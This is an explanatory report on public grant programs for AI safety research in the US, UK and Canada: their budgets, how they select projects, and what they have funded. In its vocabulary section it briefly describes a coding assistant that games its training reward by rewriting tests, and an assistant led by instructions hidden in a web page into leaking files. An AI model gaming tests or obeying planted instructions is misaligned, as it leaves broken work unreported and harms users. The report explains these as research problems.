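# Government grant programs for AI safety research and their early record

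## What public grants for AI safety research are and who gives them

Public grants for AI safety research are payments that governments make to outside researchers, most of them at universities, for work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. The United States and the United Kingdom run the best-known programs, and Canada has a smaller one. The payments began in the late 2010s, when US defence and intelligence agencies hired teams to study the weaknesses of machine-learning systems. Civilian science funders joined in from 2023. Some programs work much like ordinary science funding and others more like military procurement, and several also use money from philanthropies or AI companies.

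### The research and its vocabulary

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or unintended goals. A driverless car, for example, is a learning-enabled system, meaning that engineers train some of its parts on data instead of writing them by hand. The car may pass every test its makers set and still misread an overturned lorry across the lane, because nothing like it appeared in the training data. A safety researcher might build a monitor that detects the strange scene and slows the car. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) designed a program around this problem. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF reasoned that a fixed set of tests gives only limited assurance under new conditions, and that checking a system on every possible input may be impossible. It asked researchers to show that a system is safe under realistic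 but pessimistic conditions, and to keep monitoring it after deployment.

Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. For example, a coding assistant that is rewarded in training whenever its program passes the tests may learn to rewrite the tests, which earns the reward but leaves the program broken. Alignment researchers look for training methods that prevent this and for ways to detect it when it happens. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that runs a fund for such work, argues that current methods for training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for future systems.

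AI assurance methods provide evidence that an AI system will behave within stated limits. For example, an aviation regulator deciding whether to allow software that steers an aircraft along a taxiway would want to know how far the aircraft can drift from the centre line, how often, and in what weather. An assurance method produces those figures and the argument that supports them. It may not make the software any safer, but it helps the regulator make a better decision.

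Nearly every program uses the term interpretability, which means the study of a model's inner workings. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers set during training, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the model gave a certain answer. Researchers therefore try to find out which internal parts caused the answer. NSF wanted this work because studying a model's internals may reveal behaviour that no test of its outputs would find. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, uses the term more broadly. Its guide for university teams, *AI Forge* (2026), includes any method that makes an AI system's behaviour understandable to people, even if the method studies the system only from outside.

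Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to work correctly under deliberate attack. An attacker might put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera system mistakes it for a speed limit sign, or hide instructions in a web page so that an AI assistant reading the page leaks its user's files. A system that fails in one in a million ordinary cases can fail every time against an attacker who finds that case.

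Funders do not use these labels consistently. DARPA defines "AI control" as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, which is close to what the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls alignment. AISI also funds "systemic" safety, which it described in its grant announcement as the study of risks to society from the use of AI, for instance in schools, hospitals and banks, beyond what any single model can do. Adding up spending by label will therefore put some similar projects in different categories and group some very different ones together.

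### Why governments pay

The usual economic argument for public grants is that companies spend too little on research whose benefits they cannot keep. A company that finds a reliable way to detect hidden flaws in a model pays the full cost, but its competitors can copy the method once it is published. Accidents also hurt people who never bought the product, so the company's own losses are smaller than the total harm.

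DARPA makes a narrower case. Military systems have to work where lives are at stake, connect to old equipment and meet strict certification rules. DARPA argues that industry underfunds work on these problems because it brings no quick commercial return. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reported an early estimate consistent with this. Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, put the share of AI money that addressed security weaknesses at under one percent. This was one expert's estimate, it covered only security, and it predates most of the safety teams that the large AI companies now employ.

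Those teams are a difficulty for the argument because AI companies already have reasons to want models that behave well, since customers will not keep paying for ones that don't. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back AISI's Alignment Project, and eight leading AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped settle the research topics of AI Forge, DARPA's newest program in this field. The companies may value the research but be unwilling to fund all of it themselves, as the economic argument predicts. Or they might have done some of it anyway, in which case public money has replaced private money. DARPA is acting on the first explanation. It says it aims to make these topics less risky so that the companies will invest in them later.

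Governments have other reasons to fund this research, even if companies spend plenty on it. AISI wanted its systemic safety grants to build a wider community of researchers and to give the government a first understanding of the risks in key sectors. It also expected public confidence to speed AI adoption and so help economic growth. The Canadian government wants its own ability to understand and act on the risks of advanced AI, which would be hard to achieve if all the experts worked for the companies it has to judge.

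### Grants, contracts, prizes and tax credits

A grant funds a project that researchers have proposed, and the funder accepts that the project may fail. Under a research contract, the government buys specified work and can hold the supplier to deadlines and deliverables. A prize goes only to whoever reaches a published goal, so entrants pay for their own attempts. A tax credit cuts the tax bill of a company that spends money on research, whatever the topic.

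Tax credits are poorly targeted at safety research because a company can claim a general research credit for making a model more powerful as readily as for making it safer. Prizes need a goal that a judge can check, and for much of alignment, researchers have not agreed on what a passing result would look like. Grants and contracts avoid both problems because an official or a panel chooses the work in advance.

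In practice, grants and contracts can be hard to tell apart, and people often call both "grants". For example, universities that win AI Forge money sign a 12-month subcontract with Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, according to *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that operates the application platform. The subcontract ends with a demonstration to a council of officials, much as a contract would. But the program also expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences so that anybody may use them, which is closer to how a science grant works.

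### The funders

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. It funds proposals from scientists, engineers and educators across the country, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. NSF ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and has since archived it.

The US government set up DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to pay for research that was too risky for the armed services' own laboratories. Its program managers, who usually stay a few years, each design a research program, recommend the teams and can redirect or end their work. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does a similar job for the US intelligence agencies and reports to the Director of National Intelligence. Both agencies are among the government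 sponsors of AI Forge.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It calls itself the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It funds outside research as well as testing AI models with its own staff. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, so older grant documents use that name.

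UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) oversees most British public research money. Its councils include the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which supports university work in fields including computer science, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. UKRI contributed to AISI's systemic safety grants and backs the Alignment Project.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023 as a British counterpart to DARPA, with "programme directors" instead of program managers. Its Safeguarded AI program relies heavily on mathematics. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists teams in formal verification, which means proving that software meets a written specification, and in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. It also lists specialists in how such tools fit into society.

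### Two bodies called CAISI

Two public bodies in this field, in different countries, have used the initials CAISI. The US one began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American science policy. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, the new name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts find more aspirational than accurate.

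The US body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mainly tests AI models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its main role in grants is as a partner of DARPA and NSF in AI Forge. Its place in the government may change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House.

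The Canadian AI Safety Institute, by contrast, funds outside research as one of its two main lines of work. The Canadian government created it in November 2024, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the responsible minister. The money passes through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs the grant competitions. "CAISI" means the Canadian institute when AISI names it as a backer of the Alignment Project, but the American one in the AI Forge documents of mid-2026.

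### The programs in order

- 2017: DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, which sought continuing evidence of safety for vehicles and other machines that learn.
- 2019: DARPA started GARD, on defending models against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them, and IARPA started TrojAI, on finding secret triggers that an attacker has planted in a model.
- 2023: NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems to applicants.
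- 2024: ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, DARPA announced AI Quantified (AIQ), on mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do, and AISI announced its Systemic AI Safety Grants at a summit in Seoul.
- 2025: AISI opened its Challenge Fund and then the Alignment Project, and the Canadian institute's first ten grants went out through CIFAR, as Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported.
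- 2026: DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge on 1 June, with a call to universities in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announcement.

The research topics changed over these nine years. The early programs dealt largely with vehicles and with models that classify images. AI Forge covers agents, meaning AI systems that plan, use software tools and act over many steps, and AI that does scientific research. Its first list of topics included interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, and by November 2026 a second list on GovSignals had added assurance.

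Judging any of these programs requires asking how large it is relative to the cost of the research it is meant to influence, how it chooses projects and who makes the final decision, how quickly it pays, and what it has produced. Speed matters more here than in most sciences because a grant that takes a year to arrive may fund the study of a model that few people still use. DARPA plans to revisit its list of challenges every six months for much the same reason. Papers are easy to count, but a funder also needs to know whether anyone uses the methods in them and whether the work would have happened without the grant.

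## How much money there is and who pays

The sums are modest for government research. Among the civilian programs, ARIA's Safeguarded AI has the largest budget, at £59 million. AISI's Alignment Project is next, with about £27 million, some of it from companies and philanthropies. NSF announced $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the remaining programs are smaller.

| Program | Sum announced | Period | Awards | Size of award |
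|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m | two years from 2023 | – | – |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | up to £8.5m, about £4m of it in the first phase | from 2024 | 20 in the first phase | about £200,000 on average |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59m | from 2024 | – | – |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5m | from 2025 | – | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | over £27m | most projects 6 to 24 months | 60 | about £450,000 on average |
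| Canada's Alignment Project grants | C$1m | one year, perhaps two | 4 | C$165,000 a year |
| AI Forge | – | 12 months per project | none by August 2026 | up to $1.5m |

### Reading a headline figure

The sums in the table measure different things. An announcement usually gives the most a program may spend. The funder then chooses projects and commits money to them, sometimes less than it announced, and pays as the work proceeds.

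Official descriptions often blur the difference between money available and money awarded. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described over £27 million as available through the Alignment Project. Two weeks later the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the funders were distributing "up to £27m". By August the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) page *The Alignment Project* listed over £27 million as awarded in the first round. The difference between "over" and "up to" is trivial here, but "awarded" shows that AISI was not holding back part of the money for the second round it had promised for the summer, a possibility the February wording left open. Dividing £27 million by 60 projects therefore gives a fair average.

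Contributions in kind are harder to value. A cloud company may give researchers credits, which they can spend only on that company's computers. Funders tend to count these credits at list price, although they cost the company less to provide. Researchers also cannot use them to pay salaries. Credits are nearly as good as cash for a team running thousands of experiments on large models, but close to worthless for a mathematician proving theorems about such models.

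Overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, also reduces the money available for research. AI Forge's first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million including labour and overhead, according to GovSignals. At an overhead rate of 50 percent of direct costs, a full award would leave $1 million for research. Computing is provided on top of the capped sum, and applicants estimate their needs separately, with no fixed ceiling.

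### The NSF program

NSF announced $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, and NSF was to regrant it to research projects. Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants because it mostly advises other funders, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

The $5 million gift equals a quarter of the announced $20 million. If that total includes the gift, as such totals normally do, NSF itself contributed $15 million, or $7.5 million a year. Because both funders report the gift, anyone adding up spending across the field can easily count it twice, by recording the full $20 million as government spending and the $5 million again under philanthropy.

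### The first two UK funds

In May 2024 the British government announced up to £8.5 million for the systemic safety grants, in partnership with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) guidance shows that EPSRC and Innovate UK joined the institute in answering applicants' questions while they prepared proposals. EPSRC and Innovate UK are public funding bodies, so the total is easier to interpret than the Alignment Project's.

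AISI selected 20 projects for the first phase, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, and put about £4 million into it, or about £200,000 per project. Dividing the £8.5 million originally announced by 20 would give £425,000, more than twice the true average. The rest of the announced sum was presumably for later phases, since the government had said that the most promising proposals would grow into longer projects and could receive further funding.

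AISI's Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described it as a £5 million programme offering up to £200,000 per project. The minimum award was £50,000, so the budget could cover between 25 and 100 projects.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital from private investors, who, unlike grant funders, expect a stake in the company.

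It is unclear whether the £15 million included the computing credits. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that £15 million was available to distribute to successful proposals, which sounds like cash. But its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* described each award as a package that might combine cash, computing credits and help from expert researchers, so AISI could distribute £15 million while paying out much less in cash.

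New partners joined in February 2026, and the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the additional funding at £12 million. Almost half of that came from OpenAI, whose *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), with the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helping to administer it. The grant is about a fifth of the whole fund and would pay for roughly 12 of the 60 projects at the average award. OpenAI said the money would let AISI fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted, without influencing how AISI chose them.

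The funders' announcements do not give the UK government's own share, but they do allow a rough upper limit:

- Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million from £27 million leaves £21.4 million.
- Canada committed C$1 million, or about £0.5 million, which brings the limit down to about £21 million.
- If the total also counts £5 million in AWS credits, the limit falls to about £16 million.

Nine other backers from outside the British state may have contributed, including Microsoft, Anthropic, the Australian government and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt. The three British public bodies involved, AISI, UKRI and ARIA, have therefore probably paid less than £21 million in total, and perhaps much less. It is wrong to describe the Alignment Project as £27 million of British government spending. A more accurate estimate would require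 a breakdown of cash and credits by funder.

If £5 million of the total is credits, the average award of £450,000 is closer to £370,000 in cash. The coalition does not operate as a single fund. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, and AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with 6 to 24 months for Alignment Project awards in general. The average can therefore include both six-month and two-year projects.

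If AISI divided the £5 million in credits evenly among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000, or around $110,000. If an advanced AI chip rents for $3 an hour, that would pay for four chips running for a year, which is enough to test and modify a small or medium-sized model but far too little to train a leading one. Theoretical projects may need almost no computing, which would leave more for the others. OpenAI said in its announcement that independent researchers often find it difficult to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and heavy computing. It expected outside teams to be most useful for conceptual and theoretical work, where the big laboratories have less of an advantage.

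### Canada and Australia

Canada's part in the Alignment Project is small but unusually well documented. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported four one-year grants of C$165,000 each, with a possible second year. Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where two of the four grantees work, gave the same figure and said they would also receive specialised computing resources. Each award is worth roughly £90,000, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's average, although a second year would double it.

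Together, the four grants cost C$660,000 in their first year. Extending all of them would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the C$1 million commitment. CIFAR may expect to extend only some of the projects, or it may add money later.

These grants brought CIFAR's research program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to 16 projects. A month later, in March 2026, CIFAR announced another round of grants, worth over C$1 million, for problems that involve both technology and society. The C$1 million for alignment is easy to count twice, because CIFAR reports it as Canadian spending and the UK lists CIFAR among the backers of its £27 million fund.

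In February 2026, the UK government named the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the country's AI Safety Institute, as a new backer but did not say how much it would contribute.

### ARIA and the US defence agencies

ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI is more than twice the Alignment Project's total of £27 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* made the same comparison when the Alignment Project launched, and the ratio then was almost four to one. ARIA can afford a program of this size because it runs relatively few. Its capital budget for 2025–26 was £183.7 million, according to the *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum from the UK science department (DSIT). The £59 million equals about a third of that budget, but ARIA will spend it over several years. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, so adding the two programs'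 totals may count some of ARIA's money twice.

The Defense Department's yearly budget justification books show what each DARPA program received in past years and what DARPA is requesting for the next. DARPA, unlike British ministers, does not normally announce a single total when it launches a program. To work out the cost of a program such as GARD or Assured Autonomy, a reader has to add up the past-year figures from successive books, because the requests can change before any money goes out. The result will still overstate what research teams received, since DARPA also pays other organisations to test the teams' work. The same calculation is not possible for IARPA's TrojAI program because the agency's budget is classified.

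AI Forge's DARPA page gives no total funding figure, but a rough estimate is possible from the cap of $1.5 million per project. If the council chose ten projects per cycle, which is only a guess, full awards would cost $15 million, plus computing. GovSignals expects a new call about every six months, which would bring awards to $30 million a year. That is close to the value of the entire Alignment Project, about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. The AI Forge platform showed no active projects in August 2026. It lists 13 government sponsors, including NSF and US Cyber Command, but not how much each will pay.

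### Compared with other public research

The £4 million first phase of the systemic grants, the £5 million Challenge Fund, the £27 million Alignment Project and ARIA's £59 million add up to £95 million. This is a generous estimate of British public spending on AI safety grants, because it includes the money from OpenAI and the other outside backers.

Public investment in AI is much larger. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter to a parliamentary committee, put it at £1.6 billion over the current spending review period. The £95 million is about 6 percent of that, although the periods only partly overlap. The true share could be higher, because some of the £1.6 billion may go to safety research that isn't labelled "AI safety". EPSRC, for instance, can fund a professor who works on software verification through an ordinary grant. It would take a lot of such work to raise the share much.

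The Alignment Project is even smaller relative to the whole science budget. DSIT's memorandum puts UKRI's capital budget for 2025–26 at £9.2 billion, or about £25 million a day. The whole Alignment Project, including outside money, equals little more than one day of that budget. DSIT also received £42 million that year to try out AI in public services, more than one and a half times what the Alignment Project has awarded to 60 research teams.

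A shortage of public money is a weak explanation for the size of these safety programs, at least in Britain, where the government could double the Alignment Project with little effect on its other spending. This doesn't show that the programs are too small. UKRI pays for everything from particle physics to medical trials, and a young field may not have enough good researchers to absorb a sudden increase in funding.

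### Compared with philanthropy

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. It called Open Philanthropy the largest philanthropic funder in the field and disclosed that Open Philanthropy was also its own main funder. The Alignment Project, a government-led program, opened in 2025 with more than that, about $20 million, but part of this was private money and the projects it paid for could run for up to two years.

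Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 it was supporting Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, with a $36 million grant. That is three times Transformer's estimate of all Open Philanthropy's technical alignment funding in 2024, and about as much as the Alignment Project's 60 awards combined. The grant probably covers several years, so it does not show that yearly private spending has tripled, but one donor can now match the largest international public fund for alignment with a single grant.

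Far more private money may follow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI companies to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan noted in September 2026 that this was a modelled projection that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public as planned. The money would be spread across all charitable causes, but one-thousandth of it would be $40 million a year, more than the Alignment Project has awarded in total.

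Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. Donors whose fortunes are in AI shares would have less to give after a crash, and research findings that hurt an AI company could also reduce the field's funding. Tax-funded grants do not carry this risk, so governments have a reason to keep funding them even if philanthropy becomes many times larger. The risk is also a reason to watch where public programs get their money. OpenAI already provides a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and if the company's circumstances changed, AISI would have to replace that money or fund fewer projects.

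## Selection by outside peer reviewers: the NSF program and the UK systemic safety grants

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program and the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Systemic AI Safety Grants both used peer review, in which outside researchers in the same or related fields read the proposals and advise the funder on which to support. Officials then made the final decisions. Each program paired a general research funder with a specialist one focused mainly on AI safety. NSF's specialist partners had no vote, but in the British program the final decision belonged to the specialist, AISI.

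### What NSF asked for

NSF offered awards in two sizes. A Foundation project could cost up to $800,000 and last up to three years. A Synergy project could cost between $800,001 and $1.5 million and last up to four years, but had to include experiments on a real learning-enabled system. NSF planned up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards at each of two deadlines. The budget for each round was $10 million, exactly enough to fund all nine awards at their maximum sizes.

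US universities, colleges, and nonprofits such as independent laboratories could apply. Companies could not, but their employees could join university teams as unpaid collaborators. A university could submit any number of proposals, but each researcher could take part in only one per deadline.

NSF did not ask for a short first application. Each team wrote a full proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages and four compulsory sections, and NSF returned it unread if a section was missing. Suppose a team wanted to study a robot that carries medicines along hospital corridors. Its proposal would need:

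- Components: the parts of the system that learn from data, and why they suit the job. The robot might use a camera system trained to recognise people, because engineers cannot write a rule for every wheelchair, crutch and crawling child.
- Rationale: a plain-language statement of what "safe" means for the whole system, with margins of error, and why it matters. The team might promise that the robot will bump into someone less than once in a million trips.
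- Safety plan: the conditions under which the promise holds, such as lit corridors and dry floors, and an automated or partly automated way to measure how well the system keeps it.
- Validation: a plan to test the promise in simulation, on prototypes and on an actual system, which could be a small-scale one.

NSF said it would consider the program a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why their systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable surroundings, and then support the explanation with rigorous evidence. This standard applies to engineering practice across whole industries, so the program could fall short of it even if every project delivered what it promised.

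### What NSF ruled out

NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. For example, a more accurate pedestrian detector would save lives, but car makers already compete to build one. A method that lets the detector recognise unfamiliar inputs was eligible. NSF also excluded projects that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing uncertainty, rare extreme failures or changing conditions.

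The accuracy rule still allowed research that makes a system both safer and more capable. For example, a robot that can learn new tasks without endangering anyone is safer, but a company can also sell it sooner. A funder worried about speeding up AI development would have needed a stricter rule.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. DARPA had been funding such work through its GARD program since 2019, so the exclusion limited duplication, whatever NSF's reason for it. But accidents and attacks are hard to separate. CRASH, a University of Virginia project that NSF funded in the first round, searches for rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make a self-driving car fail. An attacker might look for weaknesses in much the same way, but the project aims to prevent accidents. The distinction is even harder to draw with chatbots, because a confused user and a malicious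 one may type the same request.

The program's researchers soon took up the excluded topic. In February 2025 they met other AI safety specialists at the University of Pennsylvania, where one of the four discussion groups covered attacks on AI models and defences against them, according to the meeting's report, *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025).

### How NSF reached a decision

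An NSF program officer, who was a scientist, engineer or educator, managed the review of each proposal. The officer usually recruited three to ten outside experts, and NSF took care that they had no conflicts of interest. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people they wanted to avoid, but the officer did not have to follow their suggestions.

Proposals had to meet the two criteria that NSF uses for all its grants, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). For this program, reviewers also judged each of the four compulsory sections, so a proposal with a strong theorem but a vague plan for testing it would do badly on one of the criteria.

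The reviewers, working alone or as a panel, generally rated each proposal and wrote comments. The program officer considered this advice and recommended to the NSF division director whether to fund the project. Once the director approved, a grants officer checked the business and policy side and committed the money. The reviewers therefore could not award grants. A program officer could, for example, pass over a well-rated proposal because a similar one was already on the list for funding.

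Unsuccessful teams received an explanation of the decision and the full text of their reviews, without the reviewers' names. This feedback is somewhat useful to teams that have already written 15 pages, since they can fix the faults and apply elsewhere.

### The rule for co-funders

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, whose gift equaled a quarter of the program's budget, could observe the review but not take part in it, and NSF alone made the award decisions. NSF let them see proposals, summaries of panel discussions and reviews with the authors' names removed. Employees of the two philanthropies could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. After the awards, NSF shares the grantees' annual and final reports with them.

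The rule made it harder for a donor to steer public money toward researchers it already supported, and it gave some protection to applicants who had criticised the donor's ideas. The philanthropies had influence before the review began, because NSF built the program on goals that all three funders shared. A donor can help choose the research topic but must accept the panel's selections, and if it dislikes them, it can only decline to fund the program again.

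NSF also barred applicants from volunteering their own institution's money toward a project. Without that ban, a rich university could have made its proposals look like better value than a poorer one's.

### Who won

NSF announced 11 first-round projects worth $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned. The average was about $990,000. At least three must have been Synergy projects, because even at their maximum sizes, eight Foundation awards and three Synergy awards would only just reach the total.

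The projects involved 15 institutions. The University of Pennsylvania, the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign each took part in two. Pennsylvania won one award of each size, according to Mallon's report for the university's robotics laboratory, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (2023).

NSF has more award records than projects, because universities working on the same project can each hold a separate award. Arizona State University, for example, was one of three universities in a project on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. ASU's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* page lists $750,000 for its share over four years.

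The second round, from the January 2024 deadline, is harder to reconstruct. The best guide is the agenda of the February 2025 meeting, in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, which lists 21 short talks by the program's lead researchers. Twelve speakers can be matched to first-round projects. The other nine talks appear to come from nine second-round projects, the number of awards NSF had planned. The actual number may be higher, because a first-round project at Princeton had no talk and a second-round project could also have been missing.

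University and other records confirm five of the nine as 2024 awards, and three of these have a known value:

- The University of Illinois received $800,000 for work on graph neural networks, which are models that learn from linked data such as payments between bank accounts, according to Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*.
- The University of New Hampshire (UNH) received $1,499,417 for robots that help older people at home, according to UNH's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*.
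- Daniel Brown of the University of Utah received $439,425 for work on learning goals safely from people, according to Brown's curriculum vitae.

These three awards total $2.7 million. If the other six projects cost the same on average, the second round came to about $8.2 million, less than the $9.1 million left in the $20 million budget. This estimate is rough because the known awards differ so much in size.

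The 20 known projects can be sorted by their main subject:

| Main subject | First round | Second round, as identified |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning and learning goals from people | 2 | 1 |
| Power systems | 1 | 0 |
| Generative and other large models | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |

Some projects could go in more than one row. For example, Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project involves robotics and would move to the first row if projects were grouped by application. Either way, the first three rows hold 14 of the 20 projects.

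The projects cover a range of autonomous machines. Princeton's first-round team is building a monitor that watches a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when needed. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University are developing ways to assess the safety of autonomous systems in unfamiliar surroundings. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* includes hitting cyclists and pedestrians among the hazards. In the second round, Purdue University won an award to test and repair self-driving software in near-collisions, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study machines controlled by software. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, planned to test their safety methods with small robotic cars in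 a model city. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann, 2025) covers groups of machines that work together in warehouses, on roads or during wildfires.

Two second-round projects are closer to alignment, though both involve robots. *No Bad Surprises* (Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones. The project aims to reduce such surprises by finding where a machine's norms differ from those its designers expected. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) describes its work as a response to the alignment problem. A system that learns its goals from human feedback may misread them, so the project seeks to calculate a limit on how badly the system could perform as a result. It would also produce "unit tests" for alignment, similar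 to the short checks programmers run on each piece of a program.

Only three projects fall under generative and other large models. Harvard's team works on theoretical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Illinois are developing ways to check and enforce safety limits on AI that produces its output step by step, as chatbots do. The third project, described in *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* (Zhao, 2025), concerns the numbers inside a large model. Engineers can train a copy of a model for one task, then subtract the original's numbers from the copy's to get a record of what changed. Combining several of these records gives one model with several skills. Zhao's team looks for the small part of each record that matters for its task.

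### Did the program pay for work that was already under way?

Broad calls can be criticized for funding existing research under a new name. Researchers adjust the project they already wanted to do, and reviewers from the same fields judge it by familiar standards. The winners' backgrounds fit this criticism. As Alur and colleagues acknowledged, most came from control theory (keeping machines such as aircraft stable), cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) or formal methods (which include formal verification). Researchers in all three fields worked on safety long before chatbots.

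The compulsory sections probably favoured these fields. A drone team can promise that its drone will not hit the ceiling and check this by measuring, but a chatbot team would struggle to define a harmless answer as precisely, because what counts as harmless depends on who is asking and why. Timing may also have mattered, since NSF published the call in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, when few university groups had safety results on large language models to build a proposal around.

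The list of winners does not show whether reviewers were biased toward older fields. The panels may have passed over many good proposals on language models in favor of robotics, or they may have received only a few proposals on language models. The number of applications in each subject would help settle this, but NSF announced only the winners.

The first reply to the complaint is that NSF wanted a program full of control theorists, because robots and vehicles were a large part of what it set out to make safer. Federal News Network said the program tried to apply lessons from building bridges and airplanes to software. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, told the outlet that software should be safe when it is released and remain safe as it adapts to new data.

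A second reply is that reliability methods carry over to other kinds of AI. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's first-round project detects data unlike a system's training data, which could be as useful for a medical chatbot as for a car. Princeton's monitor for robots resembles one that stops an AI agent before it deletes the wrong files. Companies also use human feedback to train chatbots, so Brown's work on misread goals could apply to them.

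Proofs carry over less well. Alur and colleagues found that formal verification scales poorly to large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. A proof that a drone stays inside a box offers little help to someone who wants an assistant to give honest advice. Monitoring is also limited, because a monitor often has no correct answer to compare with while the system is running. The second reply is therefore persuasive for detecting unfamiliar inputs and measuring uncertainty, but much less so for the mathematical guarantees that attracted many of the grantees.

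The third reply is that NSF aimed to create a community, and a list of project titles does not show whether it succeeded. NSF wanted people who build learning-enabled systems to work with people who reason rigorously about safety, and it required grantees to budget for an annual meeting. The organisers of the 2025 meeting brought in specialists in machine-learning theory and language. This was a sensible remedy for the narrow mix of grantees, but NSF had already made both rounds of awards. The newcomers could collaborate with grantees but not apply for the program's money.

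The meeting's report also argued for an AI safety research program that would bring these communities together. The report's contributors would be well placed to win grants from such a program, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the first program worked.

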